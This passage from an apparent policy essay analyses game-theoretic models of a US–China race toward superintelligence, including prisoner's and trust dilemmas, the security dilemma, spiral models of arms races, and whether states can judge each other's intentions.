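A worse defeat makes B smaller, so in this model fear of Chinese domination pushes the game towards a prisoner's dilemma. But that happens because caution does not stop the race: a careful China could still come first. Suppose instead that mutual restraint means nobody builds the technology, and that a country which builds it alone is certain to be first. Building alone then beats mutual restraint only if

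(1 − r) × gain from victory > r × loss from catastrophe,

where r is the risk of catastrophe. If the loss is nine times the gain, building alone pays only when r is below 10 per cent. If the loss is 99 times the gain, r must be below 1 per cent. The badness of defeat does not appear in the comparison at all, because the country loses to nobody in either case. Fear of domination is a reason to race against a country that is racing, or that might win without racing. It is no reason to race against one that has really stopped.

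In Abraham and colleagues' model, racing is always the best reply to a rival that is racing, because the rival has already imposed the whole cost c on both countries and a second racer adds nothing to it. They acknowledge that the game would change if two racers were more dangerous than one. In the example, if a second racer added more than 24 to the expected cost, a country would do better to stay cautious even when its rival was racing.

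Beliefs about timing matter because countries also earn something from AI before AGI arrives. In another version of the RAND model, AGI has a fixed probability of arriving in each round, and until it does, each country collects a return that depends on both countries' choices. In one case, a country that accelerates gains 24 and loses 15, an advantage of 9. If each country must stick to one strategy, both can remain cautious only if caution earns enough before AGI arrives to offset that advantage. If AGI has an even chance of arriving in each round, a cautious country must earn at least 9 more per round than it would by accelerating while the other stayed cautious. If the chance is one in ten, 1 more per round is enough, because the country expects to collect the returns for longer.

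A distant AGI therefore helps restraint if caution is more profitable in the meantime, but caution might not be, since companies that release models sooner may sell more. Suppose the expected loss from accelerating is 30, which gives caution an advantage of 6, but accelerating alone earns 1 more per round. Restraint holds if AGI has a 50% chance of arriving in each round but fails if the chance is 10%, because the extra profits before AGI arrives then outweigh the risk of catastrophe at the end.

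Countries that can respond to each other can also sustain mutual caution by each threatening to accelerate permanently if the other ever does. This threat works if AGI is likely to be many rounds away and both countries do better under mutual caution than under mutual acceleration. Each country must also be able to see what the other is doing. The threat weakens as AGI approaches, because a country that accelerates and wins the race can't be punished afterward.

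Repeating the game can make competition worse, as it does in Root's (2026) *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, also written for RAND. In his single-round game, the United States and China end up sabotaging each other, though cooperation would bring more growth. Powerful new weapons and the possibility of a pre-emptive strike make the competition worse too. Conditions that could support cooperation appear only when he adds existential and systemic risks that build up over time.

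### Do the reasons for racing defeat themselves?

Advocates of racing must believe that AI will be powerful enough to make losing intolerable. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that this same belief makes racing intolerable too. They grant two assumptions that they think advocates of racing need. The first is that ASI would give its first owner a decisive military advantage. The second is that states act rationally, understand what ASI could do and care above all about their own survival.

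They first argue that a race could lead to war. Because such an ASI would cancel China's nuclear deterrent, a rational China would see an American project close to success as a threat to its existence, and might attack data centres or chip factories before the project was finished. The United States could escape this danger if China did not understand ASI, but then China would not be racing. The United States could try to hide the project, but its size would make that hard. Or China might hold off because it expected to win, but then the race would be too close to leave time for safety. Good security does not solve the problem, because a China that could not steal the technology would have more reason to destroy it.

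They argue that a system able to overpower every military would be a mortal danger to its makers if it escaped their control. They also argue that it could give a decisive advantage only if its abilities grew too fast for rivals to catch up, which would leave researchers very little time to make it safe. They add that even a controlled ASI would give a handful of people overwhelming power inside their own country, so an American victory might destroy the democracy it was supposed to protect.

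Katzke and Futerman conclude that each country would rather neither built ASI, which makes the race a trust dilemma.

Advocates of racing will find the point about speed hard to answer. Anyone who claims that a lead of a few months would be decisive must accept that progress near the end would be very rapid, which increases the danger of losing control. Slower progress would reduce this danger but would also let the loser recover. The argument is weaker as a reason for a country to hold back.

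Katzke and Futerman themselves give an example in which a state concerned with survival would build ASI. The United States thinks that building it carries a 10 per cent risk of losing control. It also thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that China will build ASI if the United States does not, and that a Chinese ASI would be equally disastrous whether or not China controlled it. Building is therefore the smaller risk, and restraint becomes the better choice only if an agreement or some other assurance brings the chance of a Chinese ASI below 10 per cent.

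They reply that assurance need not be perfect, because mutual restraint is so much better than mutual racing. Their payoffs illustrate this, although their printed table seems to have two figures the wrong way round, because it makes cooperating the better choice even if the other country defects, which contradicts their text. With those figures swapped, mutual cooperation is worth 10, mutual defection 1, defecting alone 2 and cooperating alone 0. A country should then cooperate if it thinks the chance that the other will cooperate is more than one in nine.

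That low threshold comes from the sizes of the payoffs, not from the type of game. If defecting alone were worth 9 and mutual defection 6, the game would still be a trust dilemma, but a country would need to be 86 per cent sure that the other would cooperate. So showing that the race is a trust dilemma proves that stable restraint is possible, but does not establish how much trust it requires.

People also disagree about whether survival is what states want. Katzke and Futerman attribute this motive to both countries, whereas Americans who argue for racing usually attribute it only to the United States. Someone who thinks China seeks domination can accept every danger Katzke and Futerman describe and still expect China to take the risk in the hope of winning alone. The United States may also want more than survival, given that Amodei has called for democracies to achieve "robust military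 superiority". Leaders who expected to control an ASI themselves might not be deterred by the concentration of power.

### Four strategic worlds

Instead of assuming either type of game, Roussel and colleagues work out when each one arises. Two countries choose between racing and pausing, and four variables describe their situation:

- Δ is the capability gap, or how far the frontrunner leads the laggard.
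- W is the winner's advantage. It runs from 0, where losing safely is as good as winning, to 1, where the winner takes everything.
- C is the cost of uncontrolled ASI, as a multiple of the value of winning safely.
- σ is technological uncertainty, which makes the outcome depend less on speed and skill.

If there is no catastrophe, the winning country gets 1 and the losing country gets 1 − W. In a catastrophe, both get −C. The risk of catastrophe depends only on the winner's level of safety, s, which is 1 if it pauses and 0.85 if it races. A winner that races therefore creates the 15 per cent risk used in the earlier worked example.

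The stable combinations define four strategic worlds. In Safe Harmony, both countries pause. In Trust, they face a trust dilemma. In Subversion, the frontrunner pauses because it fears catastrophe and is likely to win anyway, but the laggard races because it sees a chance to overtake. In Preemption, both race even if they know it may end in ruin.

Two thresholds determine what the frontrunner does. If the laggard pauses, the frontrunner also pauses when

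C ≥ [W / (1 − s)] × (1 − exp(−B)) × P − 1.

If the laggard races, the frontrunner still pauses when

C ≥ [sW / (1 − s)] × (exp(B) − 1) × P − 1.

Here P is the frontrunner's chance of losing when both countries make the same choice, B = (1 − s)/σ measures the boost in speed from racing, and exp(B) is e (about 2.718) raised to the power B. The laggard's thresholds are the same except that P is its own, larger chance of losing.

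Suppose the countries are evenly matched (P = 0.5), the winner takes everything (W = 1) and σ is 0.1. If both pause, each has a 50 per cent chance of winning. If one races while the other pauses, its chance of winning rises to 82 per cent, but 15 per cent of those wins end in catastrophe, which makes the overall risk of catastrophe 12 per cent. Racing and pausing are equally good for that country when a catastrophe is about 1.6 times as bad as a safe win is good. If catastrophe is worse than that, each country pauses if the other does.

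Pausing against a racing rival is much less attractive. It cuts the country's chance of winning from 50 to 18 per cent, but the risk of catastrophe falls only from 15 to 12 per cent, because the reckless rival usually wins. A country would pause only if it considered catastrophe about 8.9 times as bad as a safe win is good. The table gives the thresholds for equally matched countries, calculated from the paper's formulas.

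| Winner's advantage and uncertainty | Pauses if the rival pauses | Pauses even if the rival races |
|---|---|---|
| W = 1, σ = 0.1 | C above 1.6 | C above 8.9 |
| W = 1, σ = 0.2 | C above 0.8 | C above 2.2 |
| W = 0.7, σ = 0.1 | C above 0.8 | C above 5.9 |

In the top row, the countries are in Preemption if C is below 1.6, in Trust if it is between 1.6 and 8.9, and in Safe Harmony if it is higher. Doubling the uncertainty makes both thresholds much lower, because a racer's chance against a pausing rival falls from 82 to 68 per cent and racing therefore helps less. Emery-Xu and colleagues reached the same conclusion about decisiveness, and the two models use the same kind of curve to turn a lead into a chance of winning.

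A capability gap makes the leading country more willing to pause. Suppose one country would win 88 per cent of the time if both made the same choice, with W and σ as in the top row. It pauses against a racing laggard once C is above about 1.4, because it still has a 62 per cent chance of winning. The laggard keeps racing until C reaches about 3.6, because racing raises its chance from 12 to 38 per cent. Between those values, the countries are in Subversion. If America is well ahead of China, the model therefore supports slowing down at a much lower C than if the two are level.

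The model also ties danger to speed, which can mislead. Raising the risk of racing from 15 to 30 per cent doubles the speed boost too. For equal countries with W at 1 and σ at 0.1, the threshold for pausing alongside a pausing rival falls from 1.6 to 0.6, but the threshold for pausing against a racer rises from 8.9 to 21, because the racer is now so fast. If researchers instead discovered that racing at the old speed was twice as dangerous, the thresholds would fall to 0.3 and 3.1. News that AI is riskier than people thought is therefore a much better reason to pause than the model's treatment of risk implies.

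Roussel and colleagues argue that governments increasingly recognise the cost of losing control, which would bring a stable pause closer. They cite the more than 30,000 people who signed a 2023 letter calling for a six-month pause, the 28 countries that signed the Bletchley Declaration on AI risks that year, and the AI safety institutes that several governments then set up. These are signs of growing concern, but not evidence that any government puts the cost above 1.6, let alone 8.9. A president who calls the danger a hoax puts the risk near zero, so the size of C hardly matters.

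### Which assumptions decide the answer

Roussel and colleagues say their model improves on Armstrong's by allowing the loss from catastrophe to exceed the value of victory. But Armstrong's model can represent this with a low enmity, which is the loss from defeat divided by the loss from catastrophe, both measured from a safe win. In the newer model that ratio is W / (1 + C), and the thresholds of 1.6 and 8.9 correspond to enmities of about 0.39 and 0.10. With equal countries and σ at 0.1, a country should therefore pause alongside its rival if its loss from defeat would be less than 39 per cent of its loss from catastrophe, and should pause even if its rival races when that figure is below 10 per cent.

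The scores in the earlier worked example (100 for victory, 30 for Chinese domination and 0 for extinction) give an enmity of 0.7. By these thresholds, the United States should race even if China pauses. In the worked example, however, racing against a conditional racer was a serious loss. The results differ because restraint means something different in each case.

In the model of Roussel and colleagues, countries that pause continue to develop ASI with complete safety, and one of them still wins. If a country is equally likely to win or be dominated, a mutual pause is worth 65 on the 100-point scale. Racing while China pauses is worth about 75, so the United States races. The worked example valued mutual restraint at 90 because it assumed that neither country would dominate the other, and racing alone for 75 would then be a mistake. The paper argues for a moratorium on superintelligence,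 but its model describes a careful race to build it. A real moratorium would be easier to keep than the model's thresholds suggest, at least for countries that are content with the present balance of power.

The best response to a country that is already racing depends on whose carelessness can cause a catastrophe. Abraham and colleagues assume that one country's haste exposes both to the full danger even if the careful country wins, so holding back protects nobody. Roussel and colleagues assume that a careful winner is safe, so holding back does some good, but only in the minority of cases where the slower country wins. Emery-Xu and colleagues extend their model so that the loser's carelessness can also cause a catastrophe, and find that this makes the race more dangerous. A country then gets only part of the benefit of its own precautions and remains exposed to its rival's shortcuts, so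 it takes fewer precautions.

All these models leave out uncertainty about what a rival wants, which is the uncertainty that matters most to the American argument. Some do include uncertainty about how capable the rival is. Abraham and colleagues also assume that both countries see the risks the same way. If Washington put the expected cost of accelerating at 30 and Beijing put it at 15, Washington would be a conditional racer in the earlier example and Beijing a committed one. Washington's best reply would be to race, even though it understood the danger and would have preferred to stop.

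The thresholds of Roussel and colleagues illustrate such a difference. For equal countries with W at 1 and σ at 0.1, a committed racer rates the harm of catastrophe below 1.6, and a conditional racer rates it between 1.6 and 8.9. Suppose the United States rates the harm at 3 but does not know China's figure. If a conditional China would respond at once to American racing, then by the break-even formula the United States should race only if it is more than 77 per cent sure that China is committed. If a conditional China would not notice in time, the required certainty falls to 52 per cent. Both calculations treat China's type as fixed, whereas in older models of arms races each side's fear of the other can change what both do.

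## Can the fear of a race bring the race about?

A country that arms out of fear gives its neighbours reason to fear it and arm in turn, and nobody ends up any safer. Political scientists have called this the security dilemma since 1950. It arises because no state can be sure that others will leave it alone. In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, Jervis (1978) contrasts this with life inside a country, where householders can put bars on their windows without alarming anyone except burglars. Britain, however, needed a navy to protect its shipping, and could not build one without also being able to seize German trade and colonies.

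Misunderstanding makes the dilemma worse. Leaders who know they mean no harm tend to assume their rival knows it too. If the rival arms in reply, they conclude that it must be planning an attack, since an innocent state would have nothing to fear. At a Senate hearing on the NATO treaty in 1949, Senator Tom Connally suggested that only a nation planning aggression had cause to fear the treaty. Dean Acheson, the secretary of state, agreed and cited the Biblical line about the guilty fleeing when no one pursues them. An American who takes China's AI programme as proof of Chinese ambition makes the same mistake if the programme is a response to America's.

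Governments can also overlook the peaceful option. Jervis cites a 1903 British army memorandum about a railway near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. It compared what would happen if only Britain built one, if only Russia did and if both did, and it favoured building. It left out the possibility that neither country would build. In the American debate, saying that "China won't pause" likewise leaves out the possibility that both countries would pause.

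### Offence, defence and AI

Jervis argues that the strength of the dilemma depends on two variables. One is whether offence or defence has the advantage, meaning whether it is easier to take territory and destroy armies or to protect them. The other is whether the weapons and policies that protect a state look different from those it would use to attack. Together they give four possible worlds:

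| | Offence has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| **Offence and defence look alike** | Doubly dangerous: peaceful states behave like aggressors | A dilemma remains, but states can often be safe together |
| **Offence and defence look different** | No dilemma, but aggression is possible and gives some warning | Doubly stable |

If superintelligence would bring a decisive strategic advantage, a race for it belongs in the doubly dangerous world. Even a perfect missile defence would favour offence. Under nuclear deterrence, each side is safe because it can strike back, so a state that made its cities invulnerable could attack without fear of retaliation.

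Offensive and defensive AI also look much alike. The same data centre can train a model to design medicines or to attack computer networks, and a model that finds flaws in software can help people fix or exploit them. Jervis's clearest example of a defensive weapon is a fortress, which cannot advance into enemy territory as software can.

If leads disappear as quickly as Arbel and Tokson expect, defence has more of an advantage, because a country that falls behind can recover. Jervis thinks that states which could survive a betrayal can wait for clear evidence instead of reacting to the first ambiguous sign. In the American debate over the hydrogen bomb, opponents of a crash programme thought the United States could safely let the Soviet Union take a lead, while supporters thought that catastrophe would then be "all but certain".

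A mistaken belief in an advantage can have the same effect as a real one. Before 1914, European leaders thought that offence had the advantage, so they armed heavily and prepared to strike first. In fact, trenches and machine guns favoured defence. Jervis thinks those years would have been doubly stable if governments had understood the technology they already had. Similarly, two governments that both believe AI offers a decisive advantage may race for it even if it does not exist.

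### How a small fear spreads

Baliga and Sjöström (2004) show in *Arms Races and Negotiations* that governments can be trapped in the spiral even when they understand it perfectly. In their model, two sides decide at the same moment whether to acquire new weapons. If neither does, each scores 0. A side that arms pays a cost c, and gains μ if the other side has not armed. A side that does not arm while the other does loses d.

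For AI, arming means racing, and the cost c includes both the money spent and the danger a government sees in racing. Each side knows its own c but not the other's. A side whose c is below μ, the gain from being ahead, is a committed racer. Every other side is a conditional racer, because Baliga and Sjöström assume that c is always less than d.

Let q be the probability that the other side will race, for whatever reason. Racing is then the better choice when

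c < (1 − q)μ + qd.

In an invented example, suppose that μ is 4, d is 100 and each side's cost is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 80. The chance that a side is a committed racer is then only 5 per cent. But this is enough to make the United States race if its own cost is below 8.8. Chinese officials can work this out, so they expect the United States to race with a probability of 11 per cent, and China races if its cost is below 14.6. American officials can work that out too, and the reasoning continues:

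| Step | A side races if its cost is below | Chance that it races |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.0 | 5% |
| 2 | 8.8 | 11% |
| 3 | 14.6 | 18% |
| 4 | 21.5 | 27% |
| 5 | 29.8 | 37% |
| 6 | 39.7 | 50% |
| 7 | 51.7 | 65% |
| 8 | 66.0 | 82% |
| 9 | 83.2 | 100% |

At the ninth step the threshold is higher than any cost a government could have, so both sides race, even though neither has misjudged the other's motives. There is a 90 per cent chance that neither is a committed racer and that both would have preferred mutual restraint. Making committed racers rarer would not prevent the race, because with costs spread out like this, even the smallest chance of one is enough to start the process.

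The fear spreads because there is always someone slightly less willing to race than the last person it reached. Baliga and Sjöström express this as a condition. If F(c) is the chance that the other side's cost is below c, a race is certain when

F(c) × d ≥ c

for every possible cost. In words, the chance of meeting a rival more willing to race, multiplied by the loss from being left behind, must always be at least as large as one's own cost of racing.

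The loss from being left behind, d, can therefore decide whether there is a race at all, whereas in the earlier worked example making domination worse barely changed the break-even probability. If d were 60 instead of 100, governments with a cost above 60 would rather lose a race than join it, and the fear could stop spreading when the chance that each side races reached 17 per cent. Politicians who tell the public that defeat would mean enslavement are raising d, and if Chinese leaders believe the same about an American victory, d rises on both sides.

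The process also depends on distrust on both sides. If everyone knew that America's cost was above 8.8, the United States could hold back, and China would have no reason to race unless it was a committed racer. The chance of any racing could then fall from 100 to 5 per cent. But words alone might not convince China, and the United States might need to make a sacrifice to prove its intentions.

### How much trust cooperation needs

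The political scientist Andrew Kydd published an earlier model in 1997 with only two kinds of state. As Baliga and Sjöström describe it, greedy states want war and security seekers want peace. With no states in between to spread the fear, security seekers have no reason to arm if greedy states are rare enough. Kydd also let states learn about each other from how much they armed at first.

The formula above gives the amount of trust that a conditional racer needs. It should hold back if the chance that its rival will race is below

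(c − μ) / (d − μ).

With μ at 4 and d at 100, a government whose cost of racing is 60 should hold back if it is more than 42 per cent sure that its rival will do the same. A government whose cost is 20 needs to be 83 per cent sure. The more dangerous a government thinks racing is, the less sure it needs to be that its rival will hold back.

If every government except the committed racers had a cost of 60, a 5 per cent chance of meeting a committed racer would not frighten any of them into racing. But views about AI range from "hoax" to near certainty of disaster, with many positions in between. This looks more like the continuous spread in Baliga and Sjöström's model than Kydd's two types.

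### What talk can do

Two governments that would rather not race cannot reassure each other just by saying so. A government committed to racing would say the same thing, because it also wants its rival to hold back, so neither can tell from the statement whether the other is committed to racing.

Baliga and Sjöström find a way round this. They divide governments into three types: very tough, fairly tough and normal. The very tough have the lowest costs of racing. Before choosing whether to race, each side calls itself a dove or a hawk. If both say hawk, neither races. If one says hawk and the other says dove, both race. If both say dove, normal governments don't race but very tough ones do.

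A government might call itself a hawk because it would then know exactly what its rival was going to do. Fairly tough governments value this most, since they want above all to match the other side. Normal governments call themselves doves because calling themselves hawks would draw them into more races. Very tough governments also call themselves doves, to catch normal ones off guard. Once the fairly tough governments have identified themselves as hawks, fear cannot spread across the gap they leave between the very tough and the normal.

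With the costs in the example, a race is certain if nobody talks. The next table, calculated from Baliga and Sjöström's equations, shows what talking can achieve.

| Chance that a side is a committed racer | Chance that neither side races | Share of self-described doves who race against another dove |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 44% | 23% |
| 1% | 65% | 15% |
| 0.1% | 86% | 6% |

Talk lowers the risk of a race considerably, but a government that trusts a rival's claim to be peaceful is sometimes deceived. Talk may also bring no benefit at all, because if both sides expect their messages to be ignored, a race is certain again. In this example, the arrangement fails once the chance that a rival is committed to racing passes about 8 per cent, so an American official who puts that chance at 50 per cent could not rely on it.

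Talk also fails if being first is worth too much. With a μ of 40, half the governments in the example would be committed racers. Baliga and Sjöström similarly argue that when striking first in a war brings a large advantage, the game is more likely to be a prisoner's dilemma, in which communication is useless. A government that would have held back can therefore become a committed racer if it believes that being first brings a decisive strategic advantage.

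The historical examples are mixed. In 1912 Winston Churchill proposed a "naval holiday" in which Britain and Germany would stop building warships for a year, but Germany refused and the arms race went on. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to a nuclear test ban in 1963. Ronald Reagan later called the Soviet Union an "evil empire" but still reached successful arms control agreements with it.

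### Do people see how they look to the other side?

In *Perspective Taking and the Security Dilemma* (2024), Kertzer, Ryan Brutger and Kai Quek ran matching survey experiments in China and the United States to look for the thinking behind the security dilemma in how ordinary people in each country reacted to the other. They found signs of it in both countries, and stronger signs among Chinese respondents.

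Seeing things from the other side's point of view changed which policies people preferred, but often towards escalation instead of cooperation. According to an abstract on the University of Hong Kong's *Faculty members* page, perspective-taking can backfire when people perceive a threat to their identity or goals. An American who tries to think like a Chinese leader may conclude that China wants something America cannot accept. Abbe (2026), in a monograph on how Americans and Chinese judge each other, also warns that perspective-taking has risks.

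Bell and Quek (2025) tested other remedies in parallel experiments in early 2020 and mid-2023. They prompted people in both countries to think about nuclear weapons, economic ties, the difference between offensive and defensive arms, or how each side's fear feeds the other's. None of these prompts easily made people feel less threatened. This is discouraging for anyone who hopes to end a race by explaining the security dilemma, but a survey prompt is much weaker than a real change such as a treaty or an inspection.

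These experiments were about military rivalry and the general public, and officials may think differently. But Kertzer compared 162 pairs of experimental results from political elites and ordinary people and concluded that political scientists exaggerate the differences between the two groups.

Having more power might not make officials feel safer. *The Damocles Delusion* finds that people who feel their state is powerful rely more on gut feeling, which makes them see more threats. Its evidence comes from experiments in the United States and China and from the language of American officials during the Cold War. If so, a large American lead in AI might not reassure American officials, even though it would give the United States more room to slow down.

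### The spiral in AI policy

*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) describes how fear of a rival weakens safety rules. Abiri uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the belief that a country must give up safety oversight to win the AI race. When each country acts on this belief, all become more vulnerable. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year moratorium on AI regulation by American states, but it never became law. Supporters warned that the United States would otherwise lose to China. OpenAI had told the government that the Chinese Communist Party was "determined to overtake us by 2030".

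Abiri argues that this sacrifice fails on its own terms. Leads are short, and he notes that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from nine to two per cent in thirteen months. He also argues that well-designed rules often help innovation. If so, abolishing them would do little to help the United States pull ahead, which weakens the case for abolishing them but also gives China less to fear. The spiral would then have to come from Chinese officials' beliefs about deregulation, especially if American politicians keep telling them that its purpose is dominance.

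American companies may have helped to create such a belief. Werner (2024) points out in *The AI Arms Race Isn't Inevitable* that Chinese leaders could also hear these companies warn Washington that the leader in AI would dominate everyone else. If Chinese leaders accepted that falling behind meant being dominated permanently, they would have good reason to catch up, or to stop the Americans by disrupting the production of advanced chips. Werner fears that such disruption could include an attack on Taiwan.

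Werner presents the contest over chips as a feedback loop. The United States restricted exports of advanced chips, and China limited exports of gallium and germanium, which chipmakers need. In May 2024 China also announced a $47.5 billion fund for its own chip industry. These moves are consistent with a spiral, but the fund was the third in a decade, so American pressure cannot have been the only cause. A country can also want its own chips for reasons unrelated to superintelligence.

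In September 2026, some Chinese commentators saw even American calls to slow down as a threat. *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, quoted experts who thought Amodei's proposal and the US government's refusal to pause served the same purpose of containing China. Ma Jihua, a telecoms analyst, said of the American companies, "They all want others to slow down while they keep running." Zhou Mi, a trade researcher, said Americans always expect other countries to treat them as they would treat others.

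Global Times chose these experts, and their opinions do not show what China's leaders believe. Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesman, spoke more generally, criticising "fear-mongering" and "vicious competition" and calling for AI to benefit everyone. But the experts had some basis for their suspicion, since a government that only wanted to preserve its lead would make the same demands as Amodei. He had combined his call to slow down with demands for tighter controls on chip exports and a crackdown on Chinese companies that allegedly train their models on the outputs of American ones.

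Amodei's proposal can therefore look like restraint in San Francisco and containment in Beijing. Bessent's prediction that China will not pause is almost the same as Ma's that no American company will slow down, and anyone who believes either has a reason to keep racing. The proposal would have been harder to dismiss if it had required the United States to make a concession that a country trying to keep its lead would refuse.

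### A rival that needs no provoking

All this assumes that China is at least partly reacting to the United States. Defenders of racing can reply that China is committed to racing anyway, so American restraint would not calm it and might tempt it by making victory look easier. The security dilemma arises when the other state is insecure. For a greedy state, *Fear Factor* (Glaser, 2024) gives the standard advice, which is to deter it by keeping a military advantage and showing resolve.

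The 1930s are the best example for this reply. Jervis writes that the British were inclined to think Hitler had limited and legitimate grievances, partly because of their views about what had caused the First World War. In 1935 they agreed to let Germany build a fleet 35 per cent the size of their own, a limit Hitler never intended to respect. Their policy would have suited Germany if it had been insecure, but Germany was aggressive and the policy helped it. A government that knows more about the security dilemma is more likely to mistake an aggressive state for an insecure one.

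Baliga and Sjöström's model cannot show which danger is greater, because it assumes that mutual distrust is the problem. But it helps show how restraint could tempt a rival. If American restraint let China build a larger lead, China's μ might rise from 4 to 12, and the chance that China was a committed racer would rise from 5 to 15 per cent. Restraint that leaves a country able to resume quickly is less likely to have this effect.

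Racing might even persuade a rival to give up. Baliga and Sjöström (2019), in *The Strategy and Technology of Conflict*, find that toughness on one side provokes toughness on the other when conflict does little damage and moving first brings a large advantage. Otherwise, it encourages caution. Advocates of racing who accept that a race is very dangerous could therefore hope that China would back down. But if China showed first that it would race regardless, the United States would have the same reason to back down. Each government would then have a reason to commit early, before it had learned much about the danger.

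Some evidence suggests that pressure would make it harder for Chinese leaders to give way. In a 2015 survey experiment, summarised by the University of Hong Kong, Quek and Alastair Iain Johnston asked people in China about a leader who made concessions in a territorial dispute. Approval rose when the leader gave reasons such as the cost of conflict to China's development, or accepted mediation by the United Nations, but fell when the leader backed down because of American military threats. Limits on AI might not arouse the same feelings as a territorial dispute, but a Chinese government that wanted to slow down might still find it easier to do so if the United States had not publicly demanded it.

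### Who is responsible for the threat?

Whether a rival will race can depend on what it fears, so the threat is partly a result of one's own conduct. Let p be the probability that China is a committed racer, as before, and let r be the chance that it would race out of fear if it were a conditional one. The probability that it will race is then

q = p + (1 − p)r.

Suppose that p is 20 per cent. If American speeches and policies make r 90 per cent, q is 92 per cent. If the United States can reassure China enough to bring r down to 30 per cent, q is 44 per cent. A government with a cost of 60, which should race only if q is above 58 per cent, should race in the first case and hold back in the second, even though its opinion of China's character is the same in both.

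p can also change over time. Jervis notes that pressure from a military-industrial complex can make a state value arms for their own sake. A Chinese AI programme begun out of fear of the United States could likewise give officials and companies a reason to continue it after the fear had gone, turning a conditional racer into a committed one.

American officials who say "China will race, so we must" may therefore be citing an effect of their own policy as the reason for it. The danger may still be real, and even if earlier officials provoked China, the present ones have to deal with the China they face. But they cannot treat q as a fact about China alone, and if they could lower r without giving up much and have not tried, they have not shown that racing is necessary. This matters especially to people in other countries, whom the United States is asking to accept a greater risk of catastrophe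 because of a danger it helped to create.

This responsibility also remains if the rival's motives are bad. *Security Dilemma Sensibility And China*, a commentary from the Asia-Pacific Leadership Network, expresses doubt that either China or the United States has purely defensive intentions, but still argues that feedback loops between them could cause a war. An ambitious state can also be afraid, and reassurance might remove the part of its programme that comes from fear.

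But reassurance cannot bring q below p. If the evidence supported a p of 70 per cent, even perfect reassurance would leave q above the 58 per cent threshold, and American officials could fairly say that the main reason for racing was China rather than anything they had done.

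## Can a state know a rival's intentions?

Much of the case for racing depends on p, the probability that China is a committed racer, and d, the chance that it would dominate other peoples if it won. To estimate these, American officials have to judge what Chinese leaders intend now and what they would do if they won. Some political scientists doubt that any government can judge this confidently, whether it thinks its rival is hostile or peaceful.

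### The case for doubt

Mearsheimer (2010), in *The Gathering Storm*, points out that a government can count its rival's ships and missiles, but intentions exist only in the minds of leaders, who sometimes lie to foreigners. Rosato (2014), in *The Inscrutable Intentions of Great Powers*, argues that neither a state's political system nor its behaviour is a reliable guide to its plans. In a Belfer Center policy brief, *Why the United States and China Are on a Collision Course*, he reasons that even in an open democracy, only a handful of people know the plans for using force against a major rival, and they want to keep them secret. He also notes that historians who have read the archives of Imperial Germany and the Soviet Union still disagree about whether those states wanted security or domination.

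Leaders may also misrepresent their intentions. An aggressor wants to look peaceful so that its targets don't prepare, while a peaceful state may want to look aggressive to deter attack. Chinese boasts about AI and speeches about harmony are therefore weak evidence of what China intends.

A government may not have a single intention to discover. *In the Eye of the Beholder* (Yarhi-Milo, 2013) describes how President Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, saw Soviet actions as signs of hostile aims, while his secretary of state, Cyrus Vance, thought the Soviets were merely taking opportunities. A Soviet analyst trying to learn whether Washington preferred confrontation or détente could have found a senior official on either side. In September 2026, a Chinese analyst could likewise have cited Amodei and Bessent as evidence of different American intentions.

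Intentions also change. Mearsheimer notes that nobody can say who will run a country's foreign policy in five or ten years, and Rosato adds that even the same leaders may revise their plans when the balance of power shifts or a new technology appears. Superintelligence could bring both changes. This makes d especially hard to estimate because leaders who have never thought of ruling other countries might consider it once nobody could stop them.

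Weapons are poor evidence of motives too. At the World Disarmament Conference of 1932, negotiators could not agree whether tanks and aircraft carriers were offensive or defensive. Mearsheimer gives the modern example of the Chinese navy, which calls its strategy "Far Sea Defense" and wants to protect Chinese shipping. The same ships could attack China's neighbours, who see them as a threat. He is also not reassured by China's peaceful conduct up to 2010, because China was then too weak to do much else.

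Mearsheimer and Rosato both infer that states will compete. A state that cannot be sure of other states' intentions is safest when it is stronger than all of them, so Rosato calls fierce competition between the United States and China "virtually inevitable". Their argument does not depend on China being malevolent, and Mearsheimer expects the United States to behave aggressively too. In their theory, a frightened state competes as hard as a greedy one, so p would be high whatever China wanted.

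This forecast is confident, even though the people making it doubt that anyone can read intentions. RAND's *Shaping China's Ambitions* (2022) disputes Mearsheimer's later claim that China's ambitions were bound to become militarily aggressive, and warns that such beliefs could make the rivalry more dangerous. Ashford (2021), in *Revisionist states are the cause of great-power competition*, considers China's intentions an open question. The forecast also depends on the assumption that the stronger state is safer, but a state that loses control of its own superintelligence is not. A government that understood this risk could be as suspicious as Rosato thinks it should be and still prefer not to race.

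### What conduct can reveal

Glaser, Kydd and colleagues replied to Rosato's article in *Can Great Powers Discern Intentions?* (2015). Charles Glaser's own theory starts from the difference between being uncertain about a state and knowing nothing about it. Glaser gives the example of nuclear weapons in *Interpreting the Actions of Giants*. Americans cannot read the minds of British leaders any more than those of Iranian leaders, but Britain's nuclear arsenal worries them much less than the prospect of an Iranian one.

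A government can also test its rival's motives by holding back and watching whether the rival does the same. A rival that was arming only out of fear can then relax, which gives some evidence of its motives. A greedy state loses more by relaxing because it gives up the conquests it hoped for. Rosato objects that great powers rarely disarm far enough to prove their intentions, since a deep cut would leave them exposed and might look like weakness.

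Glaser thinks that the United States and China can risk holding back to test each other's intentions because the Pacific Ocean and nuclear weapons protect them both. Superintelligence might one day make nuclear weapons useless as a deterrent, but they still work until someone builds it. A government can therefore test its rival this way more safely early in the competition than near the end.

In a later book, Rosato finds mistrust even in relationships famous for trust, such as those between Britain and the United States during their rapprochement around 1900 and between the United States and the Soviet Union at the end of the Cold War. But states can cooperate despite a good deal of doubt. The Americans and the Soviets destroyed thousands of missiles while they still distrusted each other.

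To study how officials form these beliefs, Yarhi-Milo read more than 30,000 documents on American views of the Soviet Union under Carter and in Reagan's second term, and on British views of Nazi Germany. Costly acts did change some officials' minds. The Soviet invasion of Afghanistan transformed Carter's view of Soviet intentions. After Germany occupied the rest of Czechoslovakia in March 1939, Lord Halifax, the British foreign secretary, told the cabinet that Germany was attempting "to obtain world domination".

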